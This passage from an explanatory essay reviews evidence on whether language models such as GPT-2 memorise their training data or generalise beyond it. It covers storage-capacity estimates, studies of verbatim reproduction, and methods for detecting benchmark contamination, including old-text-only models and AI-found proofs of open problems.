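Ordinary text is repetitive, so a stored copy needs only as much space as the compressed text. The fair comparison for GPT-2's 0.7 GB capacity is therefore WebText's compressed size, not its full 40 GB. The UCI Machine Learning Repository lists *OpenWebText* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, 2020), an open replica of WebText, as 8,013,769 documents and 40 GB of text. The compressed download is 12.9 GB, so GPT-2 could hold at most about 5% of it.

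Even this comparison is somewhat too strict, because a good language model compresses text better than ordinary software does. The *openwebtext dataset* has about 9 billion tokens, according to its notes. If a model needs 4 bits per token (a perplexity of 16), the whole collection takes 4.5 GB, and GPT-2's capacity is about 15% of that. But grammar and general knowledge have to fit into the same parameters, which leaves less space for individual pages.

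So GPT-2 cannot have stored most of WebText. But 5% of 8 million documents is about 400,000, so it could still have memorised a great deal. The 5% limit mainly counts against the extreme view that GPT-2 was a searchable copy of its training data.

The estimate extrapolates from models with at most 20 million parameters, but Morris and colleagues also ran a related test at full size. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GPT-2's design on 171 million passages. If these had 64 tokens each, as in their other experiments on text, the total was about 11 billion tokens, slightly more than WebText. They then used the model's loss to predict whether a given passage had been in the training data, and scored 0.546, where 0.5 is random guessing. Training on a typical passage therefore left almost no detectable trace. This agrees with OpenAI's finding that perplexity was similar on training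 and held-out text, although OpenAI may have made more passes through WebText, and repetition makes memorisation more likely.

### Copying by newer models

Chat models copy more than GPT-2's figures would suggest. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave ordinary requests to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, then searched 10 terabytes of web text for passages matching the answers. Between 7% and 15% of the models' output consisted of strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared online, while the median for human writing on similar tasks was zero. Fifty characters is about eight or nine words, close to the length OpenAI had used to measure overlap for GPT-2.

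Overlap depended strongly on the task. It was three to ten times as high in explanatory writing as in creative writing, and averaged more than 27% in encyclopedia entries. Some of this is stock phrasing that any writer might use, but stock phrasing does not explain why the models' news articles about real events overlapped almost twice as much for events from before their training data ended as for later ones. Film reviews written by people had a median overlap of zero but an average of over 7%, because a few reviewers had plagiarised heavily.

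Aerni and colleagues chose human texts newer than the models' training data. This meant duplicates could not inflate their baseline, which may have happened with OpenAI's. Chat models also differ from GPT-2 in size, data and later training, and the study can't separate the effects of these differences.

Two studies from late 2026 found little copying in more specific situations. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), GPT models wrote research papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones, some of which were probably in their training data. Beyond the abstract, the generated papers shared almost no 13-grams with the originals, and the longest shared passages were mostly titles and reference list entries. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) had models write reviews in a particular person's style. Claude Opus's reviews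 had 11 to 17 exact matches with the reviews it was imitating, and DeepSeek 3.2's had 34 to 47, compared with 58 between two sets of the person's own reviews.

None of these searches would detect a borrowed plot told in new words. *GENIE* (2026) approaches this problem by comparing stories on separate features, such as plot, setting and perspective. A program applies the same questions to each story and measures how much the answers differ, so paraphrasing a story leaves its score almost unchanged. However, *GENIE* compares stories with those by other models, and showing that a plot came from the training data would require comparing it with stories in that data.

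### New text and correct text

Random words are highly original, so novelty is informative only alongside a measure of quality. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) combines quality and originality with a harmonic mean, 2 × quality × originality ÷ (quality + originality), which is low if either part is low. Gibberish with an originality of 1 and a quality of 0.05 scores less than 0.1.

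Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, tested whether unusual wording is creative by asking 26 professional writers to judge expressions from short passages of fiction, some by people and some by models. An expression counted as creative if it was original, made sense by itself and fitted its context. For the quarter of expressions with the most unusual wording, about 91% of the judgements were "not creative". More unusual wording tended to fit the context less well in text by OLMo and OLMo-2, two open models, but not in human text. In a small follow-up, GPT-5 wrote of someone who said blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". The wording was very rare, but it did not make sense in its context.

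McCoy and colleagues found many more faults of meaning than of grammar around GPT-2's new words. GPT-2 described a tank that holds 4 ml as holding 10.4 ml, and a "no-knockout" version of something that let you be knocked out. It converted 1,240 pounds to 735 kilograms, but the correct figure is about 562. When it introduced a new acronym together with the full name, the acronym's letters matched the name 28% of the time, compared with 81% in human text. One mismatch was "ELIGO" for the Extremely Large Interactive Neutrino Experiment.

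The novelty of a text can rule out recitation, but it is not evidence that the text is accurate. Errors such as mismatched weights in pounds and kilograms suggest that GPT-2 was not copying, because published conversions are usually correct.

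## Experiments that separate generalisation from memorised answers

A model can write a new sentence that still contains a memorised answer. When GPT-2 named Darwin as the author of *On the Origin of Species*, it might have learned the fact from many pages about Darwin, or from one page that contained the test question. Researchers therefore need to check test scores separately for contamination, meaning test questions or answers in the training data. They have seven main ways to do this, all of which rely on situations where a model that recalls answers would score differently from one that works them out.

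### Removing questions that overlap with the training data

The most direct method is to search the training text for the test questions, remove any that appear, and score the model on the rest. The score should fall if the model relied on memorised answers and hardly change if it generalises.

Radford and colleagues checked whether text from GPT-2's test sets also appeared in WebText, its training data. They reduced WebText to lower-case words without punctuation, recorded every sequence of eight words, and searched for the same sequences in the test sets. They also compared each test set with its own official training set.

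| Test set | Runs also in WebText | Runs also in the test's own training set |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 0.88% | 2.67% |
| WikiText-2 | 1.63% | 0.66% |
| WikiText-103 | 2.42% | 9.09% |
| One Billion Word | 3.75% | 13.19% |
| text8 | 3.94% | 2.34% |
| enwik8 | 6.31% | 7.50% |

The average overlap was 3.2% with WebText and 5.9% with the official training sets. A system trained on the official sets would therefore usually have benefited more from overlap than GPT-2 did.

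On LAMBADA, excluding every passage with any overlap with WebText raised GPT-2's perplexity from 8.6 to 8.7 and lowered its accuracy from 63.2% to 62.9%. Only about one passage in 200 had a significant overlap. On CoQA, the reading test, WebText contained about 15% of the news documents, and GPT-2 scored about 3 F1 points higher on those. Radford and colleagues estimated that overlap added 0.5 to 1.0 points to its overall F1 score of 55. The questions themselves could not have been in WebText, because CoQA was released after the cutoff date for WebText's links.

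In the Winograd test of ambiguous pronouns, the researchers found ten items that overlapped with WebText, two of them by coincidence. Only one item appeared in a passage that gave away the answer. That item accounts for one or two of the 273 questions, so it could have added at most 0.7 percentage points to GPT-2's score, which beat the previous record by 7. One book used in the Children's Book Test, *The Jungle Book*, was in WebText, so the researchers reported results on a different set of questions.

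GPT-2's narrowest record, on WikiText-103, is less secure. Its perplexity was 17.5, against the previous record of 18.3, and Radford and colleagues did not report a score without the overlapping text. If GPT-2 had predicted 2.4% of the words perfectly because it had read them before, its perplexity on the other words would be about 18.8, worse than the old record. This is an extreme assumption, since many of the matches are common phrases. The old record-holder also had a larger overlap. Still, a small amount of contamination could account for an improvement this narrow, though it can't explain the fall from 99.8 to 8.6 on LAMBADA.

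The search also misses reworded text. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for examples that pose the same problem as a test question in a different form. They found such duplicates for every exercise in MBPP, a set of short Python problems. For instance, one program in the training data flattened a nested list, as a test answer did, but by a different method. No standard filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates on its own.

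Contamination has become much more common since 2019. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) found 27.7% of the questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge test, in a large collection of web text. Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for leaks in what the model writes. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers gave a model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers. Over many runs it reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a Python test, and in one case copied a typo.

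The researchers then marked every recited question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among four models. But this correction is too harsh, because a model may also be able to solve a question it can recite. On OpenBookQA, a science test, ERNIE's score fell from 98.6% to 14.2%. Only 14.6% of the questions could still be marked correct, so ERNIE had answered about 97% of those correctly. The fall therefore reflects how much of the test had leaked, and is little evidence of how well ERNIE would have done without the leak. Even the 97% may be inflated, since ERNIE could have trained on questions it didn't recite.

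### Writing new questions to match an old test

A question written after a model's training ended can't have been in its training data. If a model does as well on new questions as on old ones of the same difficulty, it didn't need to have seen the old ones to do well on them.

Mathematics contests supply new questions every year. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested models on the problems from each contest soon after it took place. They found strong signs of contamination in the 2024 AIME, a contest for American school students, but the best models also did very well on later contests. GPT-5 averaged 91.3% over four contests from 2025, but OpenAI released it after those contests, so its score isn't a strict test. The successor, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), adds contests from 2026, including a 30-problem AIME. With so few problems, a model that gets 90% right in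 the long run could easily score 85% or 95% by chance.

Contests also vary in difficulty from year to year. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compared each model's performance on problems from before and after its training data ended. Gemini 2.5 Pro did 14.4% better on the older problems, but some contests showed the opposite. We can't tell how much of the difference came from memory without knowing how hard each year's problems were.

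Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, dealt with this by controlling the difficulty. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, in the style of GSM8K, the set of school maths problems. They matched the number of steps and the size of the answers, then checked the match in two ways:

- Shown four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, and guessing would give 20%.
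- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones.

The new problems were therefore about as hard as the old ones, or slightly easier, but the worst-affected models scored 8% lower on them. The leading models scored about the same on both. Models with larger drops also tended to assign higher probability to the text of the old problems, as one would expect if they had seen it. Even contaminated models could still solve new problems. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored 6% lower on GSM1k but solved more than half of it.

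Zhang and colleagues included GPT-2 as a control because it predates GSM8K. GPT-2's scores on the two sets hardly differed, which supports the claim that the sets are equally hard. But GPT-2 is so weak at arithmetic that it probably solved too few problems in either set for a difference to show.

Even when test questions are new, a model may have practised others of the same type. *BeyondBench* (2025) generates problems by computer, so it can always produce new ones. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on one batch raised its score on a completely different batch from 36% to 57%. The model can't have recalled the answers to the second batch, so it had learned something general, but perhaps only about problems from that generator.

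### Altering familiar questions

Researchers can change a well-known question so that its usual answer becomes wrong. A model that relies on memorised answers should then give the old answer, while one that uses the changed wording should give the new one.

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 riddles to separate generalisation from memorised answers. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that his horse is called Friday. In the altered version, the cowboy leaves on Monday, which is three days after Friday, so the riddle has no trick.

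| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine language models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

All nine models did significantly worse on the altered riddles, though the drop varied in size and was smallest for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In about nine in ten of their errors on these riddles, the models invented a trick where none was needed. This is good evidence that they often responded to a riddle's form instead of its content, but the comparison with people is not quite fair. Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle, whereas the models had clearly learned many of them. Someone who has heard the original a dozen times might also answer the altered version too quickly. The models also answered without extended reasoning, in which a model writes out its working at length before answering.

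Coding tests show a smaller effect. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a repeat of an experiment that changed the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. The score of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and that of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Models that had only memorised the original solutions should have failed nearly all the altered tasks, so most of their skill carried over. Some of the drop may also be unrelated to memorisation, because an unusual requirement makes a task harder for any programmer.

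A model can also reveal memorisation by stating details of a test that its instructions leave out. One task in a different coding test asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. Hidden checks require each part to stay within a certain vocal range, which the instructions don't mention. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges. While solving tasks normally, it stated a hidden rule in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. Harder questions can't explain this, as they might a drop in scores.

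In earlier experiments for *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned school maths problems from GSM8K into templates so that they could vary the names and numbers. In a further test they added an irrelevant remark, for example that some of the fruit in a counting problem was smaller than average. Scores fell by as much as 65%, because models often subtracted the smaller fruit. This is a serious failure of reasoning, but it isn't necessarily a sign of memorisation, since a student who expects every number in a problem to matter might make the same mistake.

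A stronger test than changing the question is to change the rules of the task. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) tested GPT-4 and other models on addition in base 9, where the digits stop at 8 and "10" means nine. The sum 27 + 62 is 89 in ordinary arithmetic but 100 in base 9. A model that had learned how carrying works in general should be able to add in base 9 too. GPT-4 did much worse in base 9 than in base 10 but still got many sums right, which suggests that its knowledge of addition was partly general.

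People also find base 9 harder, so a lower score alone proves little. The type of error is more informative. Someone who answers 89 has ignored the new rule, while someone who answers 103 has tried to follow it and made a mistake. *MatheMagic* (2025), which also changes the rules of arithmetic, counts how often a model gives the answer that is correct under the ordinary rules. By that measure, the errors of the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, seemed to come more from trouble with the format than from applying ordinary arithmetic.

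### Comparing common and rare cases

A model that recalls answers should do best on the cases that appear most often in its training data, while a model that has learned a procedure should do equally well on common and rare cases of equal difficulty.

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), Razeghi and colleagues tested whether models are better at arithmetic problems when the numbers in them are common in the training text. They used models trained on the Pile, which is public, so they could count how often each number appeared. In some tests, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of numbers than for the rarest tenth.

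That gap is large, but common numbers tend to be small or round, which makes sums easier. Spiesberger and colleagues found a similar problem in programming tasks, where easier tasks were more likely to have duplicates in the training data. McCoy, who led the RAVEN study, and other colleagues avoided most of this problem in *Embers of Autoregression* (2024). They had GPT-4 decode a cipher that replaces each letter with another a fixed distance along the alphabet. The steps are the same for every message, yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and only 13% when it was an unlikely one.

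Even so, GPT-4 may have had a procedure. Suppose a model's procedure works half the time, and that when it fails, the model can guess the answer from memory in 80% of common cases and 10% of rare ones. It will score 90% on common cases and 55% on rare ones. The gap shows how much memory helps, and the score on the rarest cases better indicates what the model can do without it.

Two studies from 2026 measure familiarity by testing how much of a question the model can reproduce. In one of them, *From Small to Large*, twelve models scored an average of 7.4 points higher on medical questions they could reconstruct than on those they couldn't. This might be because such questions are easier. But the study also compared small and large models from six developers. The questions that only the larger model got right were less familiar to it than its average question, so memorised questions don't explain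 the larger models' advantage.

Fascendini and colleagues' altered riddles provide a cleaner control. The researchers gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. If the riddles that models recited well were simply easier, the models should have done better on both versions.

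Marcus found the same pattern in GPT-2, which named the languages of famous cities more accurately than those of less prominent places. But no procedure can work out which language people speak in a town, so the pattern isn't evidence that GPT-2 recalled answers it should have computed. A link between frequency and accuracy helps detect memorisation only on tasks that a model could do without memorising the answers.

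### Removing training data, or tracing answers back to it

In all the designs so far, researchers infer the role of the training data from a finished model. A more direct test is to remove the relevant data, retrain the model and see whether the ability disappears. The translation experiments did this and showed that a small share of bilingual pages accounted for much of the ability. If a skill survives the removal, either it came from other data or the filter missed some of the relevant data.

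Training a large model twice is expensive, so researchers more often train a finished model further on extra data. BeyondBench trained a 7-billion-parameter model directly on the questions in MATH, a set of contest problems, and the model's score on them rose from 52.4% to 97.8%. This result shows how much contamination can inflate a score, but it doesn't measure the inflation in any published score.

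Spiesberger and colleagues designed a more informative version. They split a test in half, trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half and then tested it on both halves and on a related test. The result depends on what the model learns:

| What the model learns | Half it trained on | Other half | Related test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to particular questions | Improves | No change | No change |
| How to do this particular test | Improves | Improves | No change |
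| A general skill | Improves | Improves | Improves |

On MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, scores on both halves rose by about 20 points, while the score on a related set of detective puzzles stayed flat. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, because the model hadn't just stored answers but what it learned seemed useful only for that test. The detective puzzles are weak evidence of that limit, because they may have been too hard to show a real improvement. Olmo 3 scored 28% on them, and guessing would give about 24%.

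Even a small amount of duplication can raise scores. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 items in Olmo's training data restate a test question in different words. When they trained models on MuSR duplicates at that rate, scores on the other half of MuSR rose by 10 to 11 points. If developers' own data has a similar effect, a model can score higher on a test without having seen any of the questions it answers.

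Tracing starts from an answer and works back to the training documents. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis and colleagues applied influence functions to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. These functions estimate how much a model's answer would change if a given document had been left out of training. If a model recalls an answer, the most influential documents should contain that answer. If it works the answer out, they should show the method, and the same documents should influence its answers to many questions of the same kind.

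For factual questions, the answer appeared in the smaller model's 500 most influential documents 55% of the time. For simple maths problems, it appeared 7.4% of the time for the smaller model and never for the larger one. Documents that were influential for one maths problem tended to be influential for others of the same type, and many of them contained formulas or code for the method. This is some of the best evidence that a language model can use its training text in two ways, to look up facts and to learn procedures.

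But influence functions are approximations, and Ruis and colleagues could search only 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the models' training data. An answer missing from that sample could still appear elsewhere in the data. For GPT-2, it would now be better to remove the relevant text and retrain the model. OpenWebText could stand in for WebText, and a model of GPT-2's size is cheap to train by current standards. For example, someone could remove every page containing "TL;DR" and see whether the cue still improved the retrained model's summaries.

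### Training only on old text

Removing every trace of a subject from modern web text is very hard. It is simpler to train only on documents written before the subject existed. Alec Radford, GPT-2's lead author, helped build the largest model trained this way. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes the model, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English from books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases.

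They also trained a second model with the same design and amount of computation, but on modern web text, so any difference between the two should come from the data. The modern model did better on the standard tests overall, but many of the questions would have made no sense in 1930. Removing those questions roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic, so these abilities don't depend on having read the web or having seen modern tests there.

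The most striking experiment used HumanEval, the Python test. Digital computers did not exist in 1930, so an old-text model that can only recall programs should fail every problem, while one that can generalise might learn some Python from examples in the prompt. Levine and colleagues gave pairs of old-text and web-trained models of several sizes a few random Python functions, followed by a problem, and allowed each model 100 attempts.

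The old-text models did far worse than the web-trained ones, but they solved some problems and slowly improved as training computation grew. All their correct answers were either one-line programs, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to an example. In the best answer, the model was given a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding program by changing a plus sign to a minus.

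Levine and colleagues think this success suggests an understanding of inverse functions. They may be right, since decoding requires subtraction, but a single changed character is weak evidence. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt still has a 63% chance of solving a problem in 100 attempts. A program that copied an example and changed one symbol at random might also solve a few. Comparing the models with such a program would show how much of their success required any grasp of the task. The improvement with scale is better evidence, because random changes would not get better as the model grew.

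Modern text can also get into the training data of a model meant to learn only from old text, because some documents have the wrong date and editors add introductions and footnotes to old books. Levine and colleagues used a filter to look for anachronisms, but an earlier version of talkie could still identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and the 13-billion-parameter version can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Researchers therefore can't assume the training text was clean, although leaked history doesn't mean that Python leaked too. The conversational version of talkie is less suitable for these experiments than the basic one, because Anthropic's Claude models judged its answers and supplied half of some training conversations.

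Talkie and its twin also differ in the quality of their training text. Software read the old pages from scans and made many mistakes. In a controlled comparison, raw scanned text was only 30% as efficient for training as the same text typed out by people, and automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Some of talkie's weakness may therefore come from misread letters rather than a lack of modern knowledge.

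*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduced a stricter model, TypewriterLM, with 7.24 billion parameters and a 1913 cutoff. Claude Opus wrote some of the instructions for its instruction training, but the answers used only words from old documents, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". The researchers tested TypewriterLM alongside talkie and GPT-2.

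| Test | talkie (text to 1930) | TypewriterLM (text to 1913) | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 55.8% | 43.3% | 50.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 35.6% | 27.9% | 28.2% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 49.8% | 36.1% | 48.8% |

Guessing gives about 25% on each test. talkie was trained without modern web text, apart from leaks, and did slightly better than GPT-2 on all three. So a model can reach GPT-2's scores without having seen these questions or anything else on the web. That makes it more plausible that GPT-2's scores reflect generalisation, but doesn't prove it, because two models can reach the same score in different ways. talkie also has more than eight times as many parameters as GPT-2 and far more training text, so the table does not show that old books are as good as WebText for training.

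Levine and colleagues planned to release a GPT-3-level model in the summer of 2026. *Chronologic* (2026), a September study of how well models can represent the past, still used the 13-billion-parameter talkie. A larger model could show whether the Python results keep improving or stop at small edits.

### Solving open problems

Questions that no one has answered can test for generalisation, because a model can't have memorised the answers. For example, a model that proves a theorem mathematicians had failed to prove must have done more than recall a proof. Checking the proof by computer also removes any doubt about whether it is correct.

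In November 2026 the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about when quantum computers can beat ordinary ones (The Quantum Insider, *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, 2026). The company's system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run, and the proof checker Lean confirmed it. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers the conjecture is named after, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that experts had also gone through the proof and understood it.

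A new proof can still rest on an old method, or on one that someone else has just worked out. This is at issue in the dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by about 10,000 AI agents in 88 hours, that these equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. It also says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the two months before could not have influenced its model.

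The proof is correct either way, but what it shows about the agents depends on who is right. If the agents found the method themselves, they had the central idea and carried it out. If people pointed them towards it, they completed a very difficult proof from someone else's plan, which would also be an impressive generalisation, but of a different kind. Telling the two apart would require a record of what the agents received and what the model had trained on, neither of which Lean checks.

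The number of attempts also matters. A team with a proof checker can discard thousands of failed attempts and keep the one that works. This is a good way to do mathematics, because one correct proof is enough, but it doesn't show how often a single agent would succeed.

These proofs are strong evidence that AI systems in 2026 can go beyond their training data, but they aren't evidence about whether GPT-2 could. Today's systems have had reinforcement learning and other training that GPT-2 never had, and they can work on one problem for days. GPT-2 wrote one token after another and had no way to check its work.

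| Design | Recalled answers predict | Generalisation predicts | Main loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove overlapping questions | Score falls | Score hardly changes | Reworded questions escape the search |
| Write new questions | Worse on new than old | Equal on both | Difficulty may differ; the type may be familiar |
| Alter questions or rules | The old answer returns | The answer changes with the question | The altered version may be harder |
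| Compare common and rare cases | Better on common cases | Equal at equal difficulty | Common cases are often easier |
| Remove or trace data | Ability goes with the data; sources contain the answer | Ability remains; sources show the method | Filters and tracing miss documents |
| Train only on old text | Failure on later inventions | Some success from examples | Modern text leaks in; small edits can succeed |
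| Solve open problems | No new solutions | Some new solutions | The method may have come from people |
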